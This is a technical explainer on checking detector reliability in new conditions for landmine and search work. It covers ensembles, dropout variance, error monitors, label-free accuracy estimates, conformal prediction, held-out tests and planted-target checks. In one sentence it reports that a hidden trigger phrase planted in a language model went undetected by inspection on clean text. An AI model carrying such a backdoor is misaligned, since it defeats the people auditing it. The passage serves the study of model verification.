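The separately trained networks in an ensemble usually learn from the same data but start from different random values. The variance of their answers measures how much they disagree. Suppose five networks each estimate the chance that a radar window contains a mine:

| Window | Five estimates | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 90%, 50%, 10%, 5% | 50% | 0.145 |
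| B | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| C | 3%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 1% | 2% | 0.00004 |

Windows A and B have the same mean but need different responses. In A, the networks have learned different rules for this kind of echo, so more training examples might reduce their disagreement. In B, the networks all score the echo as ambiguous, and a second sensor would probably help more.

Window C is the dangerous case if it contains a mine. When wet clay absorbs the echo, the image looks like bare ground and all five networks classify it as empty. They can also make the same error when the echo is present, because they were trained on the same examples and may have learned the same shortcuts.

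Some engineers estimate a model's error rate by training a second model on the same data and counting how often the two disagree. Suppose each model is wrong on 30 of 100 windows. If they share 15 of those errors, they disagree on 30 windows and the estimate is correct. If they share 25, they disagree on only 10, so the estimated error rate is 10% instead of 30%. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives shared errors as a reason why the method can overestimate a radar detector's performance after conditions change.

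Tests on photographs found large errors of this kind. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) compared several estimates of accuracy on collections where the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of known categories, the same kind of change as a new type of mine. The two-model estimate was off by 21 to 30 percentage points on average.

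### A dropout monitor for mines

Monte Carlo dropout, the method from the crop-mapping study, imitates an ensemble with a single network. If z_i is the set of units that the software switches off in run i, the mean and variance over N runs are

mean = (1/N) Σ f(x, W, z_i)

variance = (1/N) Σ (f(x, W, z_i) − mean)²

where f is the network's output for input x with weights W. This saves training several networks, but the N versions share almost all their weights, so they're even more likely to share an error.

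Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, applied the method to munitions lying on the surface. They took a network pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned it on 5,208 simulated images of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They ran the network 100 times on each test image, each time switching off a random 10% of the units that feed the final layer.

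The network classified all 248 clean test images correctly, so these images could not show whether high variance identifies mistakes. To produce mistakes, the researchers altered one grenade image with two "adversarial attacks", which change pixels slightly in whatever direction most misleads the network. They also looked at noisy images from the training set:

| Image | Answer | Variance |
|---|---|---|
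| Grenade, unaltered | Right | 0.222 |
| Grenade, one-step attack, weakest | Wrong | 0.278 |
| Grenade, one-step attack, medium | Wrong | 0.434 |
| Grenade, one-step attack, strongest | Wrong | 0.555 |
| Grenade, repeated attack, weaker | Wrong | 2.454 |
| Grenade, repeated attack, stronger | Wrong | 5.614 |
| A noisy training image | Right | 0.839 |

Variance rose with every attack, but no single threshold separates right from wrong in this table. A threshold low enough to catch the one-step attacks would also flag the noisy image that the network got right. (The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so these figures presumably describe the network's raw class scores.)

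Lekhak and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They set no alarm threshold and note that the variance can differ between runs and dropout settings. The classifier also needs another system to find the object first, so it can't warn of a mine that nobody has located. The study did not test rain or tall grass, which are very different from an attack designed to mislead the network.

### When to reject a whole image

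*Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz, Joy and Dokania, 2023) defines a broader task for detectors that draw boxes. A "self-aware" detector must first accept or reject each image, then draw accurate boxes with calibrated confidence on the images it accepts. It must accept images with mild or medium damage, may reject heavily damaged ones without penalty, and should reject images that contain none of the objects it was trained to detect.

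The researchers built a test set of about 155,000 images for everyday objects and another for driving, plus damaged copies of some of the images. To decide whether to reject an image, they averaged one minus the confidence over the three most confident boxes. For everyday objects, this score separated images with known objects from images without them with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.95. Averaging over all the boxes gave 0.84 to 0.86, probably because detectors draw many low-confidence boxes that match no object.

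The best detectors still scored only 43.5% on everyday objects and 44.7% on driving. These overall scores are the harmonic mean of three parts, so one weak part pulls them down. The best everyday detector scored 88.9% for accepting and rejecting images, but only 41.7% for the quality of its boxes and 29.6% for their quality on damaged images.

However, the rejection rule would work badly in a mine survey. The detector would draw no confident boxes on an image of safe, empty ground, so the rule would reject it just as it would reject an image in which fog hides everything. The researchers set the threshold by blacking out the objects in ordinary images and treating those images as ones to reject. Most images of a minefield contain no mine, so the detector would send nearly all of them to a person.

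### Predicting that someone has been missed

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor to flag images in which the detector YOLOv8 had missed a person, the error that matters in a search. They labelled an image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person in it and "safe" if it had found everyone. The monitor learned to predict this label without being given the true boxes.

The monitor compares two descriptions of the image, one from YOLOv8's internal features and the other from DINO, the forerunner of the general vision model DINOv2. It combines them, turns each into a list of 64 numbers, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the lists. Training pushes the cosine towards 1 for safe images and towards −1 for unsafe ones.

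The researchers hoped that unfamiliar images would also give a low cosine and so trigger a warning. This would almost always happen if the features of unfamiliar images were random, because two random lists of 64 numbers have a cosine near 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.125, and the acceptance threshold is 0.843. But the features aren't random, and they may resemble those of familiar images, as in the cases of feature collapse described earlier.

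The team trained the monitor on COCO photographs of people and set the threshold so that it would reject 5% of safe images. It then applied the same threshold to COCO-O, a collection of unusual images. These are the shares of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted:

| Test images | No monitor | Trained monitor | Best of three feature-based OOD monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs (COCO) | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.5% |
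| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 34.1% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Mean of all six unusual types | 29.1% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

On ordinary photographs, the monitor cut the share of missed people in accepted images from 36% to 16%. The out-of-distribution monitors barely helped, because most errors occurred in images that looked normal. This supports training a monitor on the detector's actual mistakes when conditions are familiar.

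The advantage shrank under distribution shift. In the rain, snow and fog images that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 still missed 29% of the people. Among tattoos it missed 88%, so the monitor often failed to warn about unfamiliar images. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% for both familiar and new types of image, but its results show 34.2% for the new types.

Part of the gain on ordinary photographs may come from rejecting crowds, because an image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person. If a detector finds each person with a probability of 80%, it finds everyone in 80% of images with one person but in only 11% of images with ten. A monitor that rejected crowded images would therefore score well. The COCO photographs contain about four people each, while a rescue team mostly films empty hillsides. The COCO test doesn't show how many images of empty hillsides the monitor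 would reject.

### Estimating accuracy for a whole site

Knowing that a detector's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 60% may be enough for a team, even if it doesn't know which answers are wrong. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the detector's average confidence, but this is correct only if the detector is still well calibrated, and earlier sections showed that it often isn't.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts low-confidence answers instead of averaging the confidence values:

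1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled data from familiar conditions.
2. Find the confidence level that leaves the same share of those answers below it.
3. Apply this level to unlabelled data from the new site. The share of answers below it is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a detector is wrong on 10% of familiar windows, and 10% of its answers there have a confidence below 70%. If 25% of its answers at the new site fall below 70%, the estimated accuracy there is 75%. This estimate is correct as long as the share of low-confidence answers still equals the share of wrong answers, even if they aren't the same answers.

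In their main tests, the researchers measured confidence by the entropy of the class probabilities, after correcting calibration on familiar data. These are the average differences between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points:

| Images | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet with simulated damage | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
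| Living things, familiar subtypes in altered images | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was better in every row, but an error of 11 to 18 points could hide a serious failure. It did worst on new subtypes, where confidence tends to fall much less than accuracy, as the earlier subtype study found.

The worked example from the first section shows how this happens. Half of the readings now come from targets, with a mean of 2, and half from bare ground, with a mean of 0. The detector is wrong on 15.9% of readings in dry conditions, and 15.9% of its answers have a confidence below 66%, so ATC uses 66% as its level. Rain then lowers the mean target reading to 0.5. Many target readings now look like ordinary bare ground, and the detector confidently calls them empty:

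| Estimate of the error rate after rain | Result |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 18.1% |
| ATC | 19.3% |
| Comparison with the known share of targets | 27.7% |
| True error rate | 42.5% |

The third estimate follows a method from Zang and colleagues. It assumes that targets are as common as they were in training, when they made up half of all readings. It labels the highest-scoring half of the readings as targets, then measures how far the detector's probabilities are from these labels. The assumption helps because the detector raises an alarm on only 23.4% of readings after the rain. If half of the readings are targets, it must be missing targets in at least 26.6% of all readings, however confident it is.

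Zang and colleagues prove that their estimate of the error rate is never lower than the one from average confidence. On recordings from a radar that observed a cargo ship and buoys, it was also more accurate than the other label-free methods they tried. But it can wrongly indicate that errors have risen if the share of targets changes. On dry ground with 11% targets, the detector also raises alarms on 23.4% of readings, and its true error rate is still 15.9%. A team that assumed 50% targets would wrongly conclude that at least 26.6% of the answers were wrong. A survey is meant to find out the share of mines, so deminers can rarely assume that share safely.

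Overall accuracy can stay high even when a detector misses every target, as in the earlier example of people in fog. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore correct confidence separately for each class and estimate measures besides accuracy. A team could use such a method to estimate recall, but the correction is based on data from familiar conditions and may not hold after rain.

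### Identical readings, different mines

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data in every situation. Suppose two fields give the same 1,000 radar windows, 100 of which contain a faint echo. Stones cause all the faint echoes in the first field, and plastic mines cause them all in the second. A detector that classifies every window as safe is 100% accurate in the first field and 90% accurate in the second. Any method that uses only the windows and the detector's outputs must give the same estimate for both fields, so it's wrong for at least one.

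Garg and colleagues prove that a team can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at a new site without labels from that site only if the team's assumptions leave one possible value for P(y | x), the chance of each answer given the input. This holds even if the team knows everything about the labelled training data and exactly how often each input occurs at the new site. The two standard assumptions, covariate shift and label shift, each leave only one possible value, but they can give different results for the same data.

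Suppose half of the training windows contain mines. Mines give a strong echo 90% of the time and bare ground 30% of the time, and the detector raises an alarm for every strong echo. At the new site, strong echoes drop from 600 to 400 per 1,000 windows. There are two ways to explain the drop:

| Per 1,000 windows | Training site | New site under label shift | New site under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
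| Strong echoes | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Mines | 500 | 167 | 375 |
| Missed mines | 50 | 17 | 75 |
| False alarms | 150 | 250 | 100 |
| Error rate | 20.0% | 26.7% | 17.5% |

Under label shift, mines are rarer but still return strong echoes 90% of the time. Under covariate shift, a strong echo still means a 75% chance of a mine and a weak one a 12.5% chance. For the same readings, the two assumptions give estimates of missed mines that differ by a factor of more than four. The estimated error rate rises above the original 20% under one assumption and falls below it under the other. Wet soil may fit neither assumption, because it can change the echoes themselves.

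Most estimates in use assume covariate shift, in which the inputs change but P(y | x) stays the same. Leest and colleagues note that importance weighting, which gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new data, depends on this assumption. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds outside information by combining the model's predictions with those of a separate, general-purpose model, then measures how well the original model agrees with the combination. This improved the estimates on a range of datasets. A general model may not share the detector's shortcuts, but it can't identify an object whose echo or image never reached the sensor.

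Tests before deployment can also miss errors that appear only in use. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, construct two models that differ only in how they use one input feature. That feature is always zero in the test data, so the models have identical predictions, accuracy and calibration in testing. When the feature becomes nonzero after deployment, one model's accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.41. A moisture field that stayed at zero throughout a dry test season could have the same effect.

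The researchers suggest inspecting how a model uses its inputs as well as what it predicts. This would reveal the difference between their two models, but it can miss other problems. When they planted a hidden trigger phrase in a language model, inspecting the model on clean text did not reveal the trigger.

### Resetting the threshold

A monitor could adjust the frozen threshold if it could recognise the type of image damage and had learned how each type affects the detector. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) tested this idea with a small person detector, YOLOv10-Nano. They applied 17 kinds of damage to labelled photographs and measured precision, recall and false alarms at every threshold. A second network then learned to predict these curves from the detector's internal features for a single unlabelled image. The system chose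 the threshold with the highest predicted F1 score.

The test used 1,650 photographs, each in 52 versions. The fixed threshold was 0.264, chosen on clean images:

| Condition | F1, fixed threshold | F1, adjusted threshold | F1, best single threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.272 |
| Fog | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.811 | 0.277 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.441 | 0.484 | 0.486 | 0.113 |
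| Glass blur | 0.518 | 0.585 | 0.586 | 0.079 |
| Coarse pixels | 0.354 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.048 |
| Mean of all 18 conditions | 0.641 | 0.660 | 0.662 | |

On average, the adjusted thresholds performed almost as well as the ideal threshold, but the ideal threshold was not much better than the fixed one. With coarse pixels, even the ideal threshold gave an F1 score of 0.410, less than half the score on clean images. Most of the loss came from people whom the detector could no longer distinguish from the background.

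Over all the images, recall rose from 51% to 57%, but precision fell from 89% to 80% and false alarms more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image. Using a lower threshold of 0.175 for every image achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in mean F1.

In fog, the adjustment made the F1 score slightly worse. The best threshold was almost the same as for clean images, but the monitor lowered it to 0.22 on average. The lower threshold recovered some missed people but added enough false alarms to reduce F1 overall. A rescue team might still accept this trade, since it would rather check a few more false alarms than miss someone. The result shows that the monitor can wrongly estimate how a familiar type of damage affects the detector.

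The monitor was less dependable for types of damage absent from its training. When Becker and colleagues left out Gaussian noise, the monitor still chose good thresholds for it, perhaps because it had learned from other kinds of noise. When they left out glass blur, the improvement in F1 fell from 0.066 to 0.032, slightly less than a single lower threshold achieved. In another test, they set a limit of one false alarm per ten images. The system exceeded this limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions when it used the predicted curves directly. It met the limit in all 18 after the team added a safety margin based on labelled validation images, but those images had the same types of damage as the test images.

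### Declining to answer

A system can abstain, or decline to answer, and pass the case to a person or another sensor instead of changing the threshold. It ranks inputs by their estimated risk of error and answers only those with the lowest risk. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answered inputs (risk) against the share of inputs answered (coverage). Risk falls as coverage falls if the ranking is useful, but stays flat if the ranking is no better than chance.

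Shakhovska and colleagues tested abstention on text, not on images or sensor readings. One model predicted which posts from 11 war-reporting channels on the messaging service Telegram would be widely forwarded, and another predicted which Reddit posts about the climate would attract a lot of engagement. Their monitor combined three signals that need no new labels: how different the new text was from the old, how much the words that influenced the model had changed, and how uncertain the model was. These are the error rates among answered posts:

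| Share answered | Telegram | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 70% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Out of 100 Telegram posts, the model would get 29 wrong if it answered them all. With the monitor, it answers 70 and gets about 16 wrong. The other 30 go to a person, although the model would have been right on about 17 of them. An ideal monitor would have declined only the 29 posts the model gets wrong, but this one caught fewer than half of them.

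The monitor's score also rose over time as the models became less accurate, with rank correlations of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. These figures are weak evidence because each comes from only a few months or years. With five time periods, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90.

The same study shows why confidence alone can be a poor basis for deciding when to abstain. The researchers combined each Reddit post's text with data about its author and community, then degraded the text. Giving more weight to the more confident source gave an error rate of 0.45, the same as plain averaging, because the model stayed confident about the degraded text. Also giving less weight to sources that had drifted further from familiar data reduced the error rate to 0.31. A mine-detection team that combines radar with a thermal camera could face the same problem when one sensor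 fails.

Mine clearance also needs a different measure of risk, because the overall error rate counts a false alarm and a missed mine equally. A curve of missed mines per hectare against the share of the ground the system clears without help would be more useful.

### A guarantee that depends on the conditions

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s to give abstention a statistical guarantee. The system returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Suppose a team has 99 labelled radar windows that it did not use in training:

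1. For each window, calculate one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new window, keep every answer with a probability of at least 30%, which is one minus 0.7.

If the model gives a new window an 80% chance of containing a mine, the set is "mine". At 55%, both "mine" and "no mine" stay in the set, and the system passes the window to a person. If the new window comes from the same conditions as the 99, its own score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. The set therefore contains the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%, even if the model is badly calibrated. (In conformal prediction, this probability is called coverage, which is not the same as the share of inputs answered.)

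The 90% guarantee is an average over all windows. If one window in 1,000 contains a mine, the system can meet the guarantee while missing every mine. To avoid this, the team can set the cut-off for the answer "mine" using only windows that contain real or test mines.

The guarantee also fails when conditions change. Suppose the labelled windows were nine-tenths sand and one-tenth clay, and the sets contained the correct answer for 94% of sand windows and 54% of clay windows. The average is 90%, but it would drop to 58% in a district with the opposite proportions.

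Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee by weighting each labelled example by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

where p_old(x) is how common input x was among the labelled examples and p_new(x) is how common it is in the new conditions. In the soil example, a sand window gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and a clay window gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. The system then sorts the scores as before, but sets the cut-off where the weights, instead of the number of windows, add up to 90% of the total. The new window's own weight counts towards that total, as if it had the worst possible score.

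The researchers tested this on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from wing sections, predicting a range of values for each. Ordinary 90% ranges contained the correct value 90.2% of the time in familiar conditions and 82.2% after a simulated shift. Using the weights raised this to 90.8%. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had created the shift, but a survey team would have to estimate them.

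Weighting makes the labelled data less informative, because a few examples carry most of the total weight. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is (Σw)² / Σw². With 900 sand windows and 100 clay windows, this gives 123, so the 1,000 labelled windows are about as informative as 123 from the new district. Guarantees that must hold for one particular labelled set can require even more labelled data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the weight is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. Bounds that scale with the largest weight are then as loose as if the whole labelled set were about 21 times smaller.

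The method stops working when the new conditions never occurred in the labelled data. If a team moves to laterite and has no labelled laterite windows, p_old(x) is zero, and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. As the new window's weight grows without limit, its share of the total approaches one, and the set has to include both answers. Every window then goes to a person, which is safe but makes the detector useless. The outcome could be worse in practice, because software that estimates weights from samples may give laterite a large but finite weight. The system would then return normal-looking answers with no valid guarantee.

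Correct weights don't help either if the meaning of a reading has changed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes weights for covariate shift and for label shift, but each works only if its assumption holds. In the rain example, a reading of −1 came from a target 2% of the time on dry ground and 35% of the time after rain. Giving the dry readings of −1 more or less weight would still leave 98% of them labelled "no target".

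## How should a detector be tested and watched in a new place?

Without labels from a new site, a team can't be sure how many targets a detector misses there. Before relying on the detector, the team needs to test it on existing data in a way that resembles the move to the new site, and then check it on known targets there.

### Why a random split flatters a detector

Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy on images kept out of training. The simplest way to choose those images is at random, one by one. Suppose a drone video shows each mine in ten frames, and each frame has an 80% chance of going into the training set. For any test frame, the chance that none of the other nine frames is in the training set is 0.2^9, or about one in two million. Nearly every test frame therefore has a close copy in the training set, and a detector can score well by recognising the particular mines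 and patches of grass it saw in training.

This can happen even when frames don't overlap. Neighbouring patches of ground tend to share soil, plants and history, and mines tend to lie in clusters. *RELand* (Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system for mapping landmine risk in Colombia, points out that randomly chosen test cells would therefore give over-confident results.

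The remedy is to hold out a whole group of data, chosen to match what will change in use. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, counted how 137 studies of floods, wildfires and other hazards tested their models. The last column gives the share of studies that used each split for their main result:

| Held out of training | What the test measures | Share of studies |
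|---|---|---|
| Random samples | Accuracy on more data from the same places and times | 35.0% |
| Blocks of land | Accuracy on separate ground in the same area | 5.1% |
| A period of time | Accuracy in another season or year | 19.7% |
| A whole event, such as one flood | Accuracy in a new event | 22.6% |
| A region | Accuracy in a new region | 18.2% |
| A sensor | Accuracy with a new instrument | 1.5% |

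Some studies used more than one split, so the shares overlap. Overall, 71.5% reported at least one harder test somewhere in the paper, on an unfamiliar event, region, period or sensor. New sensors were tested least often, in only two studies. None of the ten studies that fine-tuned a large pretrained satellite model held out a sensor for its main result. The large mine-detecting radar comparison, which held out one lane at a time, also used a single radar system.

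A held-out test covers only the changes it contains, so images from next summer give little evidence about winter. Soil, light and camera angle may all change together in a new country, as in SULAND_v2, so the test measures the total loss of accuracy but not its cause. Holding out all the data from one device can expose a failure that a random split hides, as it did for the attack classifiers that fell to chance level on one new device.

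A team also must not use the held-out group to make any decision before the test. If it chooses its alarm threshold on images from the test site, the site is no longer new to the system. Farajpoor and Narimani add that a site missing from the fine-tuning data may still be in the archive the model's developers used for pretraining.

### When accuracy hides a collapse

In *An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard*, Karim, Nojabaei and Foroutan (2026) tried to map the hazard from metals leaching out of coal ash at four power stations in Virginia. They took measurements from groundwater wells, estimated the values between the wells, and labelled each 20-metre pixel as higher or lower hazard. About three-quarters of the pixels were labelled higher hazard. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicted each pixel's label from satellite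 images and data on soil, climate and terrain.

The researchers first trained and tested the model on separate blocks of land at the same site. They then trained it on three sites and tested it on the fourth:

| Site | Accuracy, same site | Accuracy, held-out site | Accuracy of always answering "higher" at held-out site | Recall for lower hazard, same site → held-out site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.924 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.745 → 0.000 |
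| B | 0.768 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.121 → 0.007 |
| C | 0.828 | 0.742 | 0.756 | 0.365 → 0.008 |
| D | 0.888 | 0.745 | 0.754 | 0.651 → 0.027 |

The model had almost stopped distinguishing the classes and labelled nearly every pixel "higher", although its accuracy of about 0.74 could look like only a moderate loss. Each held-out test contained more than 12,000 lower-hazard pixels, and the model correctly labelled between 5 and 332 of them. Balanced accuracy was about 0.5 at every site, the same as guessing.

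The safer class was the rarer one here, so the detector raised false alarms when it fell back on the common answer. On a minefield, mines are the rarer class, so a detector that failed in the same way would report empty ground everywhere and still be highly accurate. A test report should therefore give recall for each class and compare the detector's accuracy with that of a detector that always gives the same answer.

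The tests within each site also overstated what the model had learned, even though a buffer of 160 metres separated the blocks. The model's soil data had a resolution of 250 metres, its surface temperature data 1 km and its humidity data about 12 km. These values change smoothly across a site, and so does a hazard map made by estimating values between wells. The model could therefore use soil and temperature as a rough guide to location. When Karim and colleagues removed the vegetation data, which should have shown the effect of the metals, the model did about as well at two sites and better at the other two. At site B, distance from the ash alone scored higher than every set of satellite and environmental data on a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

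A preconditioned mine detector given coarse soil readings could take the same shortcut, learning which part of a site it is in instead of how the soil changes an echo. Testing it on a whole site held out of training should reveal this, but testing it on held-out blocks of a training site might not.

### Mine maps tested by municipality

RELand estimates landmine risk from records instead of sensor data. It uses 70 facts about each 500-metre square of land, such as its distance from past mine incidents, coca crops and roads. In the 15 municipalities the researchers studied in the department of Antioquia, only 1.6% of the squares had contained mines.

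Demining organisations in Colombia plan their work by municipality, so Dulce Rubio and colleagues held out one municipality at a time. In a harder test, they trained on all 15 municipalities and tested on five in another department, Bolívar.

Deminers usually find mines near the sites of past incidents. A model can score well on this fact alone, but it will then raise false alarms around old incidents and miss mines far from any. To weaken this shortcut, the researchers used a method called invariant risk minimisation. They divided the training squares into an "easy" group, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and a "hard" group, where it doesn't. Training then minimised

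Σ [L_e + λ (dL_e/dw)²]

where L_e is the model's error (its loss) in group e, w is a number that multiplies the model's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is taken at w = 1. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the error in one group, the derivative is not zero and the penalty grows. Training therefore favours a rule that suits both groups at once.

The table shows means over the test municipalities, with the standard deviation of the AUC in brackets. The last column is the average number of mine-free squares that the model ranked above a mined one, so lower is better:

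| Test and model | AUC | Area under precision–recall curve | Mine-free squares ranked above a mined one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antioquia, plain network | 0.893 (0.118) | 0.277 | 198 |
| Antioquia, with invariance training | 0.942 (0.034) | 0.317 | 107 |
| Bolívar, plain network | 0.878 (0.093) | 0.039 | 722 |
| Bolívar, with invariance training | 0.918 (0.024) | 0.047 | 292 |
| Bolívar, full RELand model | 0.937 (0.012) | 0.104 | 247 |

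Invariance training raised the average AUC and made AUC vary much less across municipalities. The reduced variation may matter more to a team entering an unknown area, because that area may not be typical. The full RELand model adds a step that selects the most useful facts.

However, a network that used only the distance to the nearest past incident had a larger area under the precision–recall curve in Bolívar (0.131) than RELand did. This result varied so much among the five municipalities that the ranking is uncertain. The method also required the researchers to know which shortcut to penalise, but builders of a radar detector may not know which features of an echo will stop working in wet soil.

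### How many planted targets a check needs

A test on old data can't replace a check at the new site, where a team can bury harmless targets and count how many the detector finds. If the true miss rate is p and the targets are independent, the chance of finding all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the detector misses a target, the team needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

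| Miss rate to be shown | Targets needed with no misses | Targets needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A good detector can easily fail such a check. One with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of finding all 299 targets.

These numbers apply to one set of conditions. Three soils, three moisture levels and four seasons make 36 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each would take 10,764 targets. If the team spreads 300 targets over all 36, each combination gets about eight, and finding all eight shows only that the miss rate there is below 31%. A detector that misses one target in five in wet clay would have about a one-in-six chance of finding all eight there.

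Most teams couldn't bury more than 10,000 targets, so they have to narrow the claim. They might use the detector only on dry sand in summer and autumn, which would take about 600 targets to test. They might also accept a weaker bound and send a second instrument over the same ground.

Repeated passes over one target don't count as new targets. If the result depends entirely on the mine and the soil around it, driving over 30 mines ten times each gives no more information than driving over them once, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. The same reasoning applies to sites. If a detector passes at five randomly chosen sites, it could still fail at up to 45% of similar sites.

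A much smaller check can reveal a sudden, large drop in recall. In the first section's example, rain cut recall from 84% to 31%. Suppose the team tests ten planted targets every morning and stops if the detector finds five or fewer. The team would stop needlessly on about 1% of dry mornings, and after the rain it would have a 94% chance of noticing the loss.

### Checks on the ground

Military researchers from the United States, Australia and Canada compared soils by burying the same types of targets, at the same depths and in the same layout, at several sites (Talbott, Rosen and Koehn, 2018, *Standardized Down-Looking Ground-Penetrating Radar (DLGPR) Data Collections*). Each lane was 200 metres long, with targets every 5 metres. In Canada, the researchers left the targets in the ground from autumn into a frozen, snowy winter so they could compare seasons without digging again. Leaving targets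 in place also lets the soil settle, which makes the targets more like old mines.

In Australia, the radar system found 95% to 100% of the targets in the best lanes and only 25% to 35% in the worst. Two of the four sites had both kinds of lane, so a check in one lane may not apply to another at the same site. The worst lane stood out for its targets' low scores rather than for very confident false alarms. For one kind of target, a score threshold of 3 caught every example in the best lane and just over 60% in the worst.

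The team also buried a calibration target in each lane, made of two metal discs with a height difference of 10 cm. The delay between their echoes gives the speed of the radar wave, and therefore the soil's permittivity:

ε = (c × Δt / 2D)²

where c is the speed of light, Δt the delay and D the height difference. A delay of about 1.4 nanoseconds means a permittivity of 4, and a delay of 2.3 means about 12. The Australian lanes ranged from 3.0 to 12.0. A team could compare such a measurement with the soils in its training data. But permittivity alone doesn't reveal how much of the wave the soil absorbs, so a familiar value doesn't guarantee that the detector will work.

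Talbott and colleagues proposed a separate green, yellow and red meter to warn the operator of poor conditions. It measures how much the radar signal varies before the echo from the ground arrives. Grass probably scatters the pulse and raises this variation. A straight line fitted to the nine Australian lanes predicted the share of targets found to within 10%. But the researchers judged the line on the same lanes they had fitted it to, and they hadn't tested the colour limits on other data. The meter might also stay green over bare wet clay, because the clay absorbs the pulse below the surface.

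A second sensor can help estimate how many mines the first one misses. Suppose radar finds 60 mines, a metal detector finds 50, and 40 of the mines are found by both. The radar found 40 of the metal detector's 50, which suggests that its recall is 80% and that there are 75 mines in total. This works only if the two sensors miss mines independently. If another 25 deep plastic mines are invisible to both, the radar's true recall is 60%, but you couldn't tell that from the two sensors' results.

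For camera searches, a person can review some of the frames that the detector marked as empty, but a small random sample is weak evidence when targets are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 frames show a person and the detector finds 16 of them, with no false alarms. If someone reviews 300 of the remaining frames at random, there is a 78% chance that the sample includes none of the 84 missed frames. Reviewers would need to check about 3,600 frames for a 95% chance of finding at least one. They could find more by choosing frames with scores just below the threshold, but they should also review some at random, because the detector may have scored its misses far below the threshold. In fog or darkness, the reviewer may miss the person too.

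Placing people or dummies in the scene avoids this problem of rarity, because the team knows which frames should contain them. Automatic monitors can then help the team decide when to repeat the check, for example after the images or soil readings change.

### Retrain, simulate or stop

After a failed check, the team should look at the raw recordings of the targets that the detector missed. In the worst Australian lane, the researchers could see a target's echo at two depths but not at the deepest. The detector may be able to learn an echo that is visible in the recordings, but if there is no echo, the team needs to use another sensor or wait for a drier day.

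Retraining on local data is the most direct remedy, and it worked for the Army's thermal classifier after its move to Arizona. The results from Bolívar were mixed. Dulce Rubio and colleagues adjusted their models on four municipalities there and tested them on a fifth, repeating this so that each of the five was tested once. RELand's AUC rose from 0.937 to 0.949, but its area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.104 to 0.029. That area depends heavily on the highest-ranked squares, where a demining team would probably start. The plain network's AUC fell from 0.878 to 0.790. The models may have fitted the peculiarities of the four municipalities because they had so few mined squares to learn from.

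Retraining also uses up labeled targets. The team can't test the new version on targets used to train it, so they have to bury others for the next check.

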